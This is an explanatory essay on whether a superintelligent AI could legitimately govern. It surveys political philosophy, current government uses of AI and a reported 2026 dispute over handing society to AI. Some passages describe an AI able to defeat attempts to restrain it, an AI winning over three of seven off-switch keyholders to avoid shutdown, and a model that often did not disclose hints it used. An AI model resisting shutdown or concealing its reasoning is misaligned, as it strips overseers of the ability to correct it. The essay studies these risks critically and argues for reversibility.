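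Opinion outside the United States may be quite different. In the 2021 survey by IE University, Chinese respondents were much keener than Britons to replace some politicians with AI. Fear of criticising the authorities can't easily explain the Chinese answers, since a frightened person would be more likely to defend the politicians. Some respondents may have had local officials in mind, whom people in China trust less than the central government.

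The question about pets comes closest to separating comfort from control. As Koenfucius describes it, people would live in bliss without material worries, but AI would do nearly all the work and make nearly all the decisions. The wording probably influenced the answers. Few people like to compare themselves to a dog, and the same life might have been more popular if it had been called "a long and comfortable retirement". Even so, a superintelligence that aimed only at happiness would design a life that many people say they don't want.

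They might change their minds once they were living it. But if they did so because they had adjusted to their circumstances (an adaptive preference), their change of mind would be poor evidence that the people who refused in 2026 had been wrong.

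## Whether better results would give an AI the right to rule

Most Americans told pollsters in 2026 that they didn't want AI to rule, but people can refuse something that would be good for them. Suppose a superintelligence would govern better than people do by a measure everyone accepts, with shorter hospital queues, more honest courts and fewer wars. Philosophers disagree about whether such results would give it the right to rule. Most of them had human rulers in mind, so some of their arguments apply better to an AI than others do.

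### The case from results

The philosopher Richard Arneson defends a plain version of instrumentalism. In *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, he says that where democracy is legitimate, it is because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), he specifies that impartial moral principles should determine which results are best.

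Voters help decide what their neighbours must pay in tax and what they can go to prison for, so a vote is a small share of power over other people. Arneson thinks nobody is entitled to such power by birth. Most people would agree about dukes, but he thinks this is true of ordinary citizens too. They have a right to a share of power only to the extent that giving it to them leads to the best results overall. In the same way, a school chooses the bus driver who will drive the children most safely, and a worse driver can't complain that she had a right to the job. Arneson is writing about human governments, but his reasoning implies that an AI should rule if that would lead to the best results overall.

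Choosing a government always means comparing it with the alternatives. Arneson points out that to defend an undemocratic government for Canada, one need only show that it would do a bit better than anything else available, not that it would do well. The argument then depends heavily on which alternatives count as available. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with someone building AI at a large company, who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it much better than everyone dying.

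That is an instrumentalist argument with very few options. Arneson distinguishes between the systems a country could have if enough people were persuaded and those it could have given what people believe now. The AI developer took for granted that companies would build superintelligence. If enough people could be persuaded to stop them, AI rule would have to produce better results than both stopping them and extinction.

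We also have to count a system's results over its whole life. Arneson opens with the example of the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin. According to one biographer, Bukharin wanted a fairly mild dictatorship in the 1920s, with private farming and cultural freedom but no political freedoms. This would have been far better than the forced collectivisation that followed. But Bukharin lost to Stalin, and Russians could not vote for Bukharin instead.

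Suppose democracy scores 6 a year and an AI government scores 10, but each year the AI has a 5% chance of going permanently wrong, after which it scores nothing. If nobody can remove it, its expected total over thirty years is about 149, compared with 180 for democracy. If people can restore democracy for good after one lost year, the expected total rises to about 235. An instrumentalist therefore has a strong reason to want AI rule to be reversible, even if votes have no value in themselves. That reason weakens as the risk falls. At 1% a year, even an AI that nobody could remove would have a higher expected total than democracy for about 110 years.

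Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) starts from the rights of the governed. Brennan thinks a murder conviction should not bind the defendant if the jury didn't understand the evidence, because the defendant had a right to a competent jury. Elections also impose decisions on people who didn't choose them, so he thinks citizens have a similar right to a competent electorate. He thinks real electorates often fall short, and he concludes that a country may adopt epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, if it works better than democracy. An epistocracy might, for example, give extra votes to people who pass a test.

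Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sees a superintelligent ruler as the logical extreme of epistocracy, but Brennan's jury example doesn't justify one. A competent jury doesn't lose its right to try a case because a better jury is available. Competence is a minimum standard, so human voters would lose their power only if they fell below it, however competent the AI was. To justify replacing competent people with a more competent AI, Brennan would also need Arneson's premise that the best results decide who should rule.

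The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2026 that the state is a service provider, which people may automate like any other. The comparison works well for issuing passports but less well for running prisons. A customer who dislikes a bank can close the account, but a government taxes people who want none of its services and locks up those who refuse to pay. Somebody also has to decide which services the government provides and who pays for them.

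Someone who shares Alexander's view could reply that existing governments also coerce people, mostly without the real consent that Hume failed to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can think democracy is better than the alternatives and still deny that anyone has a duty to obey it. If no parliament has ever had a right to be obeyed, it would be odd to reject an AI for lacking one. We would only need to ask whether the AI had good enough reasons for coercing people.

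Zhou (2026) reports in the critical essay *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* that if an AI had the wisdom and benevolence of a god, Alexander would have people give it a single instruction, "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." This proposal depends mostly on what "benevolence" means. An AI that wished everyone well might still have to choose between maximizing total welfare and helping the worst-off, and "as you see fit" leaves that choice to the AI.

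### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. His point doesn't depend on the expert being human. A satnav may find the quickest way to the airport, but a driver who turns the other way has not disobeyed anyone.

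In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court set a similar limit on software. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, as long as the judges were warned about its limitations and did not let it determine the sentence. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers. Even if it had been extremely accurate, someone would still have had to explain why it should decide how long a person spends in prison.

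Estlund's point leaves open whether an expert could become the boss another way, such as by winning an election. He thinks political authority must be justified in a way that is acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. A superintelligence could weaken this objection to rule by experts. If it had correctly forecast every recession for thirty years, few people could reasonably deny that it was an expert on recessions. But people could still disagree about how much unemployment to accept in exchange for lower inflation, and its forecasts would not show that it was an expert on that.

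Brennan replies to Estlund that his own argument only takes power away from the incompetent and doesn't give anyone the right to rule. This reply is fair if a competence test excludes a tenth of voters and the rest go on ruling as before. But if the test excludes every human, only the AI is left, and its supporters still have to explain why it may give orders.

### Equality with no human on top

Thomas Christiano argues that a government must treat people as equals in a way they can see. An AI might build a clinic in a northern village and none in a southern one after weighing thousands of facts about roads, ages and illnesses. Even if it gave the two villages equal weight, the southern villagers couldn't tell. If they each had a vote, they could at least see that their say was equal to everyone else's.

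This objection applies whether the ruler is a machine or a king, because it concerns what the governed can see. The AI could help by publishing the waiting times for each village, but some villagers might think equal treatment means equal waiting times, while others think it means equal health. Christiano argues that when people disagree about justice in this way, they can all recognise an equal say in decisions as a form of equality.

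Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff are more concerned with hierarchy between people. As Arneson explains, Kolodny thinks social equality is valuable in itself. People threaten it when they have more power than others, can give orders that others mostly obey, or receive a kind of consideration that should go to everyone or no one. Viehoff compares citizens to friends. If one friend knows most about hotels, the others may be wise to take her advice, but if she always decides where they go on holiday, they are no longer on equal terms.

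An AI ruler might escape this objection. Arneson notes that on Kolodny's view, citizens need equal influence over political decisions, but that can mean none at all. If a random process that nobody controlled settled every question, no citizen would have any influence, and nobody would stand above anyone else. The same could be true if an AI that nobody controlled made the decisions, just as friends remain equals when they let a guidebook choose their hotel.

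It would matter a great deal who controlled the AI, though. If Ana owned the company that trained it and could change its behaviour, she would stand above Ben and Cleo much as if she ruled them herself. A country would therefore need to ensure that no citizen, including the engineers, had special influence over its decisions.

People might also come to treat the AI as a superior. Arneson imagines a leader who has all the political power but keeps everyone else equal to one another, which is still a hierarchy with one person at the top. An AI that had no interests of its own and made no claim to respect would be more like the guidebook. But if citizens flattered it and competed for its favour, they would be living under a superior, though not a human one. Kolodny's and Viehoff's objection is therefore stronger the more the AI resembles a person.

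Even where the objection applies, it may not be decisive. Arneson imagines a mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland in which a permanent Protestant majority used fair votes to subordinate Catholics. He thinks this society would rank very low on social equality despite being democratic, and that an undemocratic one could do better.

Elected governments have a similar problem with equality. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) argues that equality is a good reason to prefer elections to hereditary monarchy, but is hard to reconcile with letting officials rule largely as they see fit until the next election. The paper allows that good results could be some reason to accept such a system. Anyone who accepts powerful officials for that reason can't reject an AI simply because it would have more power than a citizen, although voters can remove the officials.

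### A kind master

Philip Pettit objects to power that people cannot control, however kindly it is used. If a slave's master never gives an order, the slave can do as he likes, but he still isn't free, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. For Pettit, one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Governments interfere with people constantly, but this isn't domination if citizens can effectively contest what the government does. Pettit suggests an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery.

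Kolodny's standard is more lenient than Pettit's in one respect. Unequal power does not count against social equality if the powerful are firmly disposed to refrain from using it because doing so would wrong the others. A superintelligence that could seize power but firmly refused to, out of respect for people, would meet Kolodny's standard but fail Pettit's.

Pettit's objection probably applies to a superintelligence. Only an agent can dominate someone, so a flood can ruin a farmer without dominating him, but a superintelligence that makes plans and responds to resistance is much more like an agent than a flood is. The agent doesn't have to be human, since a company can also dominate its workers.

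However, the objection is to uncontrolled power, whether or not the AI holds office. An AI that set a town's bus fares would have some authority over passengers, but it would not dominate them if the council could overrule it or switch it off. A superintelligence that held no office but could defeat any attempt to restrain it would dominate everybody. Denying it the right to rule would not make people free in Pettit's sense. For that, they would have to keep it under control or not build it.

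Supporters of AI rule might answer that developers could make the AI permanently friendly. People would then not have to keep pleasing it, as a slave must keep pleasing a master whose kindness may fade. But they would also be stuck with the AI's original idea of their interests. If the developers had got something wrong, or people's needs changed, nobody could change the AI.

Luck (2025) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. Many religious people already believe in a God who could overrule any choice they make, and few of them consider this a misfortune. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that domination must ruin a life. It is less helpful in deciding whether to create such a ruler, because a company's engineers could make mistakes in designing a superintelligence, and believers don't think God was designed this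 way.

People sometimes have good reason to accept domination. A patient under anaesthetic is completely in the surgeon's power for a few hours and may be much better off for it. But she chose the operation and expects to wake up. If people permanently handed power to an AI, those born afterwards would spend their whole lives in its power without having chosen it.

### Obeying a mind that people cannot follow

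Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority may provide the best argument that an AI could have a right to rule. On this view, an authority is legitimate for someone if obeying it helps them do what they already have reason to do better than following their own judgment would.

For example, Ben has good reason to avoid dangerous combinations of medicines. He correctly judges whether a combination is safe 70% of the time, while an AI does so 95% of the time. He does best by always following the AI. If he follows it only when he agrees with it, he is still following his own judgment and is right only 70% of the time. Raz therefore thinks that an authority's instructions should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, within the limits of its authority.

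This kind of authority can cover some people and some matters but not others. A pharmacologist who is right 98% of the time has no reason to defer to Ben's AI. Raz also makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. An AI could therefore have authority over most people's choice of medicines, but not over the pharmacologist's, or over anyone's choice of spouse. Governments usually claim much more authority than this, but Raz thinks most of them claim too much.

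Ben doesn't need to understand how the AI reaches its conclusions, because he can check how often it has been right. Rost agrees that this makes Raz's theory the most promising path to legitimacy for AI, but doubts that people governed by a superintelligence could check its record. Nobody would know what would have happened without its policies, and the AI would be changing the conditions that people would use for comparison. It could also predict which statistics people would judge it by and improve those without improving anything else.

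Rost sees a regress here that is also a problem for the argument from results. To evaluate the AI independently, people need measures that capture what they care about. But the AI may be the only one able to tell whether they do, so people would need its help to evaluate it.

People can partly avoid the regress because they don't need a complete theory of welfare to count infant deaths or find out whether judges take bribes. A country could also apply the AI's policy in half its districts, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. These checks would expose large failures that appear quickly. They would be much less useful if the AI ran excellent hospitals for forty years but neglected something nobody had thought to measure. Raz's test could therefore support obeying an AI on medicines or traffic long before it could support obeying one on war or children's education.

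### Guardians and crowds

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl argued against guardianship, Plato's idea that a small group with superior knowledge should govern. Guardians would need extraordinary knowledge and virtue, and Dahl thought no identifiable group had ever shown enough of either. Rost points out that a superintelligence might have the knowledge, so critics of guardianship could no longer rely on the objection that guardians would know too little.

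Dahl's doubts about virtue would remain. Rousseau's ideal lawgiver cares about people's happiness, but a superintelligence could understand people perfectly without caring about them, and people would find it hard to tell whether it cared. Dahl also valued what self-government does for those who practise it. He called democracy a gamble that people who act autonomously will learn to act rightly.

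People who gamble on governing themselves instead of accepting human guardians might eventually get better laws, but they might never catch up with a superintelligence. A father lets his teenage daughter cook bad dinners because she will one day have to cook without him, but people with a reliable AI might never have to govern without it. They could still keep governing themselves because they valued doing so, but they would have to accept worse laws.

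Hélène Landemore defends democracy on the grounds that it produces good results. She argues that a large group of people who think in different ways can outperform individual experts by deliberating and voting. Her case relies partly on a theorem of Condorcet's, which implies that if 1,001 voters each have a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time.

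The vote of such a crowd could outweigh the opinion of even a very good AI. If the AI is right 99% of the time, its opinion is about as strong as evidence as a 23-vote majority among these voters. Suppose the AI says yes, while 520 people vote no and 481 vote yes. The 39-vote majority is stronger evidence than the AI's opinion, and the chance that "no" is right is about 96%.

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, but real voters don't. If a million of them all watch the same news, together they may know little more than a few dozen would. If they all ask the same AI how to vote, their majority adds almost nothing to the AI's advice. The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer, which may not be true of a choice between constitutions.

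Another reason to value differences between people, Takahashi argues, is that together they can detect errors that no single way of thinking would reveal. A nurse may notice a danger in a new law that an economist overlooks. Rost replies to Landemore that diverse groups may have an advantage only over minds of the same basic kind, and that nobody has established whether they would have one over a superintelligence. The AI might also create its own diversity by running many versions of itself, though versions with the same training could share blind spots.

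If people notice things that a superintelligence misses, it could ask them. Landemore's argument would then be a strong reason to consult people but a weaker reason to let them decide. The best argument for letting people vote might be that a ruler who doesn't need their votes has less reason to keep asking them.

### Rost's six conditions

Rost argues that these theories assume rulers and the governed have roughly similar minds, which nobody needed to state while all rulers were human. Rost calls this assumption cognitive comparability. If it holds, citizens can follow a ruler's reasons, judge its record and recognise an abuse of power.

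Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited job, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. National governments keep all other powers, must renew the arrangement periodically, and have a legal right to suspend or end it. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. Even so, the AI has trouble meeting each of the six conditions Rost sets for a government.

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
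|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for the AI's authority | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if the AI fails | Structural failure that better design might fix |
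| Accountability | It explains itself and faces sanctions | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist however developers built the AI. Subsidiarity fails because the AI's role would tend to grow. Legislatures that liked its work on the treaty might vote to give it responsibility for fisheries, then trade. Each vote would be democratic, but the legislatures might end up with little left to decide. Emergencies and unclear boundaries between subjects would add to the pressure to expand its role. An independent court could enforce the boundaries, and several AIs could check one another so that government did not depend on one system.

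Rost considers legitimacy harder because John Rawls requires that citizens be able to understand and accept the reasons for political power. Rost separates reasoning that people can't yet see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be of the second kind, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways humans can't. If people made it stick to reasoning they could follow, it would lose that advantage.

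This is too pessimistic, because an answer can be hard to find but easy to understand. Ana, Ben and Cleo might need a superintelligence to discover that charges of 62, 19 and 9 would leave them all better off, but each of them could check it in seconds. In the flower game, researchers wrote a simple rule that approximated the AI's complicated one and worked about as well. Some of a superintelligence's policies would probably be hard to simplify this way, but a country could still gain a lot by adopting only the ones people understood.

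Non-domination may be the harder problem. When an official has too much power, a country can change the rules or replace the official. Rost argues that if the danger comes from the gap in ability between AI and humans, such reforms no longer address its cause.

Rost treats each of the six conditions as necessary, so failing any one is enough to reject a proposal. Rost concedes that this is demanding and that existing institutions don't satisfy all six perfectly. He reports that critics find too little political contestation in the European Union, and that the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis gave the new Financial Stability Board no power to enforce its standards. If these shortcomings count as failures, Rost's rule would reject existing institutions. Otherwise, the rule needs a threshold for each condition, which Rost doesn't provide.

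The rule that a single failure is always fatal also conflicts with one of Rost's best observations. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but a legislature can still question its governors and replace them, so one check makes up for another. Rost argues that with a superintelligence, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would tend to fail together, because all three depend on people's ability to evaluate what it does. But under the rule, no check can ever make up for another, so it isn't clear why failing together would be worse than one failing alone.

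Consider a government with three checks, each with a 10% chance of failing. The table gives the chance that the government is unacceptable.

| | Checks fail independently | Checks always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One failure is enough to reject it | 27.1% | 10% |
| Only failure of all three is enough | 0.1% | 10% |

If the checks always fail together, the chance of rejection under Rost's rule falls from 27.1% to 10%. Failing together is a danger only if a strong check can compensate for a weak one, in which case it makes an unacceptable government a hundred times more likely. Rost is right to worry about correlated failures, but the worry fits better with weighing the six conditions together than with treating each as a veto.

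Rost anticipates a different criticism, that a test built from democratic theory is bound to reject a ruler whom citizens can't understand. Rost replies that the six conditions give varied results for human institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and sentencing software doing badly on legitimacy. That shows the test can tell human institutions apart, but it doesn't give an instrumentalist like Arneson a reason to accept non-domination as a condition. Arneson would compare the AI with the treaty inspectors it would replace, and if they were bad enough, he might choose the AI even though it failed several conditions.

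Corrigibility has the strongest case for being a veto, even for an instrumentalist. If people can shut the AI down, they can recover from a mistake about any of the other conditions, and in the earlier example this raised the AI government's expected score from 149 to 235. Rost's historical model is Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis, and resigned after sixteen days. Roman dictators had to go on living among people who expected them to give up power and could punish them if they didn't, whereas a superintelligence would have to accept limits it could overcome. Rost thinks it might do so on reflection, because keeping people's trust would help it govern well, but nobody has yet shown how to guarantee this.

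## Delegating government to AI

Proposals for AI in government differ in how much power they give the AI and how easily people can take it back. Large transfers of power are not always the hardest to reverse. Cincinnatus held almost unlimited power as dictator of Rome and gave it back after sixteen days. A city that lets software set its parking fines gives away very little power, but it may never get that power back if it dismisses the staff who used to set the fines.

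Delegation means giving an agent a task or power while keeping the ability to review its work and end the arrangement. Handover means giving AI lasting control over society's direction, whether or not people could take it back.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What people still decide | How they take the power back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writes a proposed rule | Whether to adopt it | They vote it down |
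| Advice | Recommends a choice whenever one comes up | Every choice | They stop following the advice |
| Bounded decisions | Decides cases within legal limits | The limits and the appeals | They repeal the law |
| Revocable handover | Sets society's direction | Whether to continue | They vote to end it, and the AI complies |
| Permanent handover | Sets society's direction | Whatever the AI leaves to them | They can't |

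The biggest step is from letting an AI make limited decisions to handing it control of government that people can later take back. If a council repeals the law that lets software set parking fines, its own officials switch the software off. But when an AI runs the police, the banks and the power grid, people can take back control only if it cooperates.

### Governments that already use AI

In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT about who pays to replace stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it hadn't told his colleagues that an AI wrote it. They could have rejected it like any other bill, so they gave up no power. But they might have read it more carefully if they had known that no colleague had thought through each clause.

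In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to draft and amend laws with AI. The planned system would link the country's laws to court rulings and public services, track the effects of each law and suggest changes. Officials expected it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. Two months later the prime minister announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an adviser from January 2026.

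Both plans belong near the top of the table because people still approve every law, but those people are the UAE's hereditary rulers and their ministers. The Federal National Council, the closest thing the country has to a parliament, can give its opinion on a bill but can't block it. Ordinary Emiratis have no vote on laws, whether AI or people draft them. Faster drafting may also leave less time to object.

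Albania went further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a chatbot that already helped people use government services online, as the minister for public procurement. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on government contracts and free them from corruption. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so he can easily take those decisions back, but he also controls the software that would make them.

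Software can't take a bribe, but the people who write its criteria can still favor a bidder. An official who wants a cousin's firm to build a bridge can require experience that only that firm has, such as having built two bridges of the same length in the same valley. The software will then choose the cousin's firm, and the choice will look impartial. Losing bidders need to be able to challenge the criteria as well as the scoring.

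Automated decisions can do great harm even when the method is simple. From 2015 the Australian government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. The government demanded money back, and claimants had to find old payslips to prove the calculation wrong. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

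Anyone who had worked for only part of a year could have spotted the flaw. Review was slow because each claimant saw only their own incorrect letter, and the burden of proof was on the people who could least afford a lawyer. The government could have reversed the scheme at any time but took years to do so.

### Alexander's five proposals

No country has tried a handover of government to AI, so the evidence consists of proposals and arguments about them. The best known come from Scott Alexander's post "Against Against Handover", published in October 2026. In the newsletter post *AI*, Michael Parekh (2026) explains that Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think that AIs with the right goals might serve those interests best if they were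 in control. Alexander finds this plausible.

Alexander calls the five versions Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In their usual political senses, the first four names suggest governments that people could end, some more easily than others.

"Kemalist" refers to Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic and modernised it under one-party rule. After his death the army saw itself as the guardian of his constitution, and it removed several elected governments before returning power to civilians. An AI acting as moderniser or guardian might prepare a country for elections or leave them in place. But the guardian decides when to step in and when to step back. Turkish civilians eventually brought the army under control, but controlling a superintelligence would be much harder.

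If Anthropic's AI model Claude were president, it would hold an office that countries already know how to limit. Voters could refuse it a second term and a legislature could remove it, provided that the police and army obeyed them and not the president. A parliament of AIs could be easier to control if constituents could replace their own members. But if all the members ran on the same model, replacing one would change little, and a single fault could affect every vote.

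In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI with this job, a Night Watchman, would leave pensions, schools and bus fares to elected governments, so it would be given much less authority than a President Claude. But to stop every war and every dangerous rival AI, it would have to be stronger than anyone who might want to remove it, which could make it harder to remove than a President Claude.

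In the version called God, people would ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it saw fit, and could reverse its decisions only if the AI thought they should. Teslo quotes the condition that people must first "determine to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned, meaning that its goals are the ones people want it to have. Teslo doubts that they ever could. The condition also leaves open whose satisfaction counts, since a company's safety team might be satisfied when most of the population was not.

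Teslo regards *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, as the most concrete account of handing government over to AI. Under any such plan, somebody must decide who can switch the AI off. If nobody can, the handover is permanent. If the engineers at one company can, the handover also gives them power over the government, because they can threaten to use the switch.

A country could divide control of the AI's off switch among several institutions. Suppose seven institutions hold keys and five must agree to shut the AI down. This protects against a plot by four or fewer, but any three can block a shutdown, so an AI trying to stay in power would need to win over only three. If two keys were enough, six institutions would have to refuse for a bad AI to keep running, but any two could threaten everyone else with a shutdown.

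### The dispute of late 2026

The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports on a Harvard lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser. Ball said the AI industry has largely accepted that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society and will increasingly control governments and companies. He called this a silent consensus because people in the industry share the intuition that it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. OpenAI later published Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, as his own view.

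Believing that handover is inevitable could help make it happen. In the court game, each party leader defied the court because they expected the other to. Similarly, a company that expects its rivals to give their AIs control may see no point in keeping control itself, even if all the companies would prefer to keep it.

Teslo's *Handing over humanity*, published in November, criticises both those who welcome handover and those resigned to it. Teslo asks what democracy would mean if people no longer decided the world's direction, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to this. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the essay, so these numbers are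 a newcomer's impression, not survey results.

Two weeks later, Axios published Mills's article about Anthropic employees who favour handover in many cases. It relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders can't tell how many employees hold this view or what kind of authority they have in mind. Mills also reports that an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has often called for human control of AI, and that the company trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

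Supporters of giving AI more authority often compare it with self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. The argument works well for driving because passengers and pedestrians all want fewer crashes, and anyone can count them. It is weaker for choices such as how to divide a budget between hospitals and pensions, where people disagree about what to count.

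Mills lists several of Amodei's remarks. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he suggested one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using standards derived from human values. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

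Amodei rejected the Axios report on the day it appeared. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he believes neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared AI rule to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He also said the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its reporting.

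Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply to public administration. The passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, and a regulator can refuse to approve an AI's cancer drug. But an AI that handles a family's housing benefit claim from start to finish also decides how much public money the family gets, and the family can't take its claim to another government. A clearer test would be whether the decision binds people who did not ask for it, and whether anyone other than the AI can overturn it. By that test, the suggestion about distributing resources would count as a form of government, unless people could change the standards and appeal.

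Executives at rival companies also publicly opposed handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said people must remain in control as AI becomes more capable. Castro notes that this is close to Amodei's stated position. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. All of them had something to gain from the argument, including Amodei, whose company had sold shares to the public the week before.

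In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, the blogger Connor Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. For example, Parekh notes that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". These statements are good evidence that the idea has support at Anthropic, but weaker evidence of what Amodei wants now, since someone can expect a handover without favouring it and can change their mind.

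Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the alternatives suggested by people who reject handover are either worse than handover or so unstable that they would collapse. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. He thinks most AI leaders know that handover is unpopular and a poor solution, but have nothing better to offer than vague talk of democracy.

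Competition is one reason human control might be unstable. Suppose two companies use equally good AIs, but one has a manager approve each decision, which takes a day and rarely changes the decision. That company will lose business to the other and may drop the approvals. Armies face stronger pressure. Mills reports that Amodei told CBS that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first.

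The pressure is much weaker in a city's housing office, because no rival will take over its claimants if it spends an extra day on each decision. Human control could therefore last for decades in ordinary administration but collapse in war or finance. Mowshowitz is right that a slogan about human agency is not a plan for those cases. But refusing to build superintelligence has a similar weakness, because every company and country able to build it would have to refuse, and each might fear that another was cheating.

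### How administrative law controls experts

People who want a concrete way to delegate to AI without handing government over to it can borrow from administrative law, which governs public agencies. A legislature may set up an agency to limit mercury in drinking water because its members don't know what limit would be safe. It then has to control people who know more than it does and may want something different. Caputo argues that people who delegate to AI face the same problem, and uses American law to suggest how they might handle it. Caputo is writing about using AI to govern AI, but many of the methods could apply to other rules.

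The legislature first gives the agency a particular job and an "intelligible principle" to follow, a requirement the Supreme Court set out in 1928. Congress must be especially explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. In 2022, for example, the Court ruled that a general power to regulate pollution did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country's electricity supply away from coal. Caputo suggests that people might likewise keep some matters, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military, for themselves or for AIs under close human supervision.

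The agency then publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. It must consider them and respond to the important ones, but it doesn't have to do what most commenters ask. People who will live under a rule often know things that the agency does not. Caputo would require an AI to take comments into account and give reasoned answers.

A court can later take what lawyers call a "hard look" at the agency's reasons. In a 1983 case that Caputo cites, the government had scrapped a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It said most carmakers would fit belts that drivers could easily detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court overturned the decision because the government had not considered requiring airbags. The judges didn't need to be experts in car safety to notice that the government had skipped an obvious option.

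Courts also require an agency to defend a decision with the reasons it had at the time, not with better ones that its lawyers thought of later. This requirement is difficult for an AI to meet. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and found that the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model mentioned the hints in only about a quarter of the cases where it used them. Caputo's hope that people will see an AI's motives more clearly than a human official's therefore depends on better ways of monitoring its reasoning. A simpler check is to change one fact and run the case again. If an AI's stated reason for refusing a claim is that the applicant has too much in savings, it should approve the same claim when the savings are removed.

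Since 2024, American courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law that it administers. By the same reasoning, an AI shouldn't have the final say on how far its own powers extend. Caputo also suggests that humans approve large shifts in resources and risk thresholds.

### A city's housing-benefit rules

Suppose a city council asks an AI to write new rules for housing benefit. Of the 30,000 households that claim it, 10,000 are £600 a month short of what they need for rent and basic costs, and the other 20,000 are £200 short. Covering every shortfall would cost £10 million a month, but the council has £6 million.

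The council has to choose the objective. An instruction to "help those in need" would probably count as an intelligible principle in an American court, but it would leave the most important choice to the AI. Here are two reasonable ways to follow it:

| Objective | Households £600 short | Households £200 short |
|---|---|---|
| Meet as many households' needs in full as possible | A third get £600 and the rest get nothing | All get £200 |
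| Make the largest remaining shortfall as small as possible | All get £467 and are still £133 short | All get £67 and are still £133 short |

Both rules cost £6 million. The first fully meets the needs of about 23,300 households but gives nothing to about 6,700 of the poorest. The second leaves nobody more than £133 short but meets no household's needs in full. The council should therefore vote on the objective before the AI starts drafting, and settle other political questions, such as whether new arrivals qualify, in the same vote.

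The AI might then point out that under the second rule, a household that gets £467 and starts earning £100 more would lose £100 of benefit, so it would have no financial reason to work the extra hours. The AI could offer versions that let people keep part of what they earn, and show how much less each version would leave for households with no earnings. The council would choose among them.
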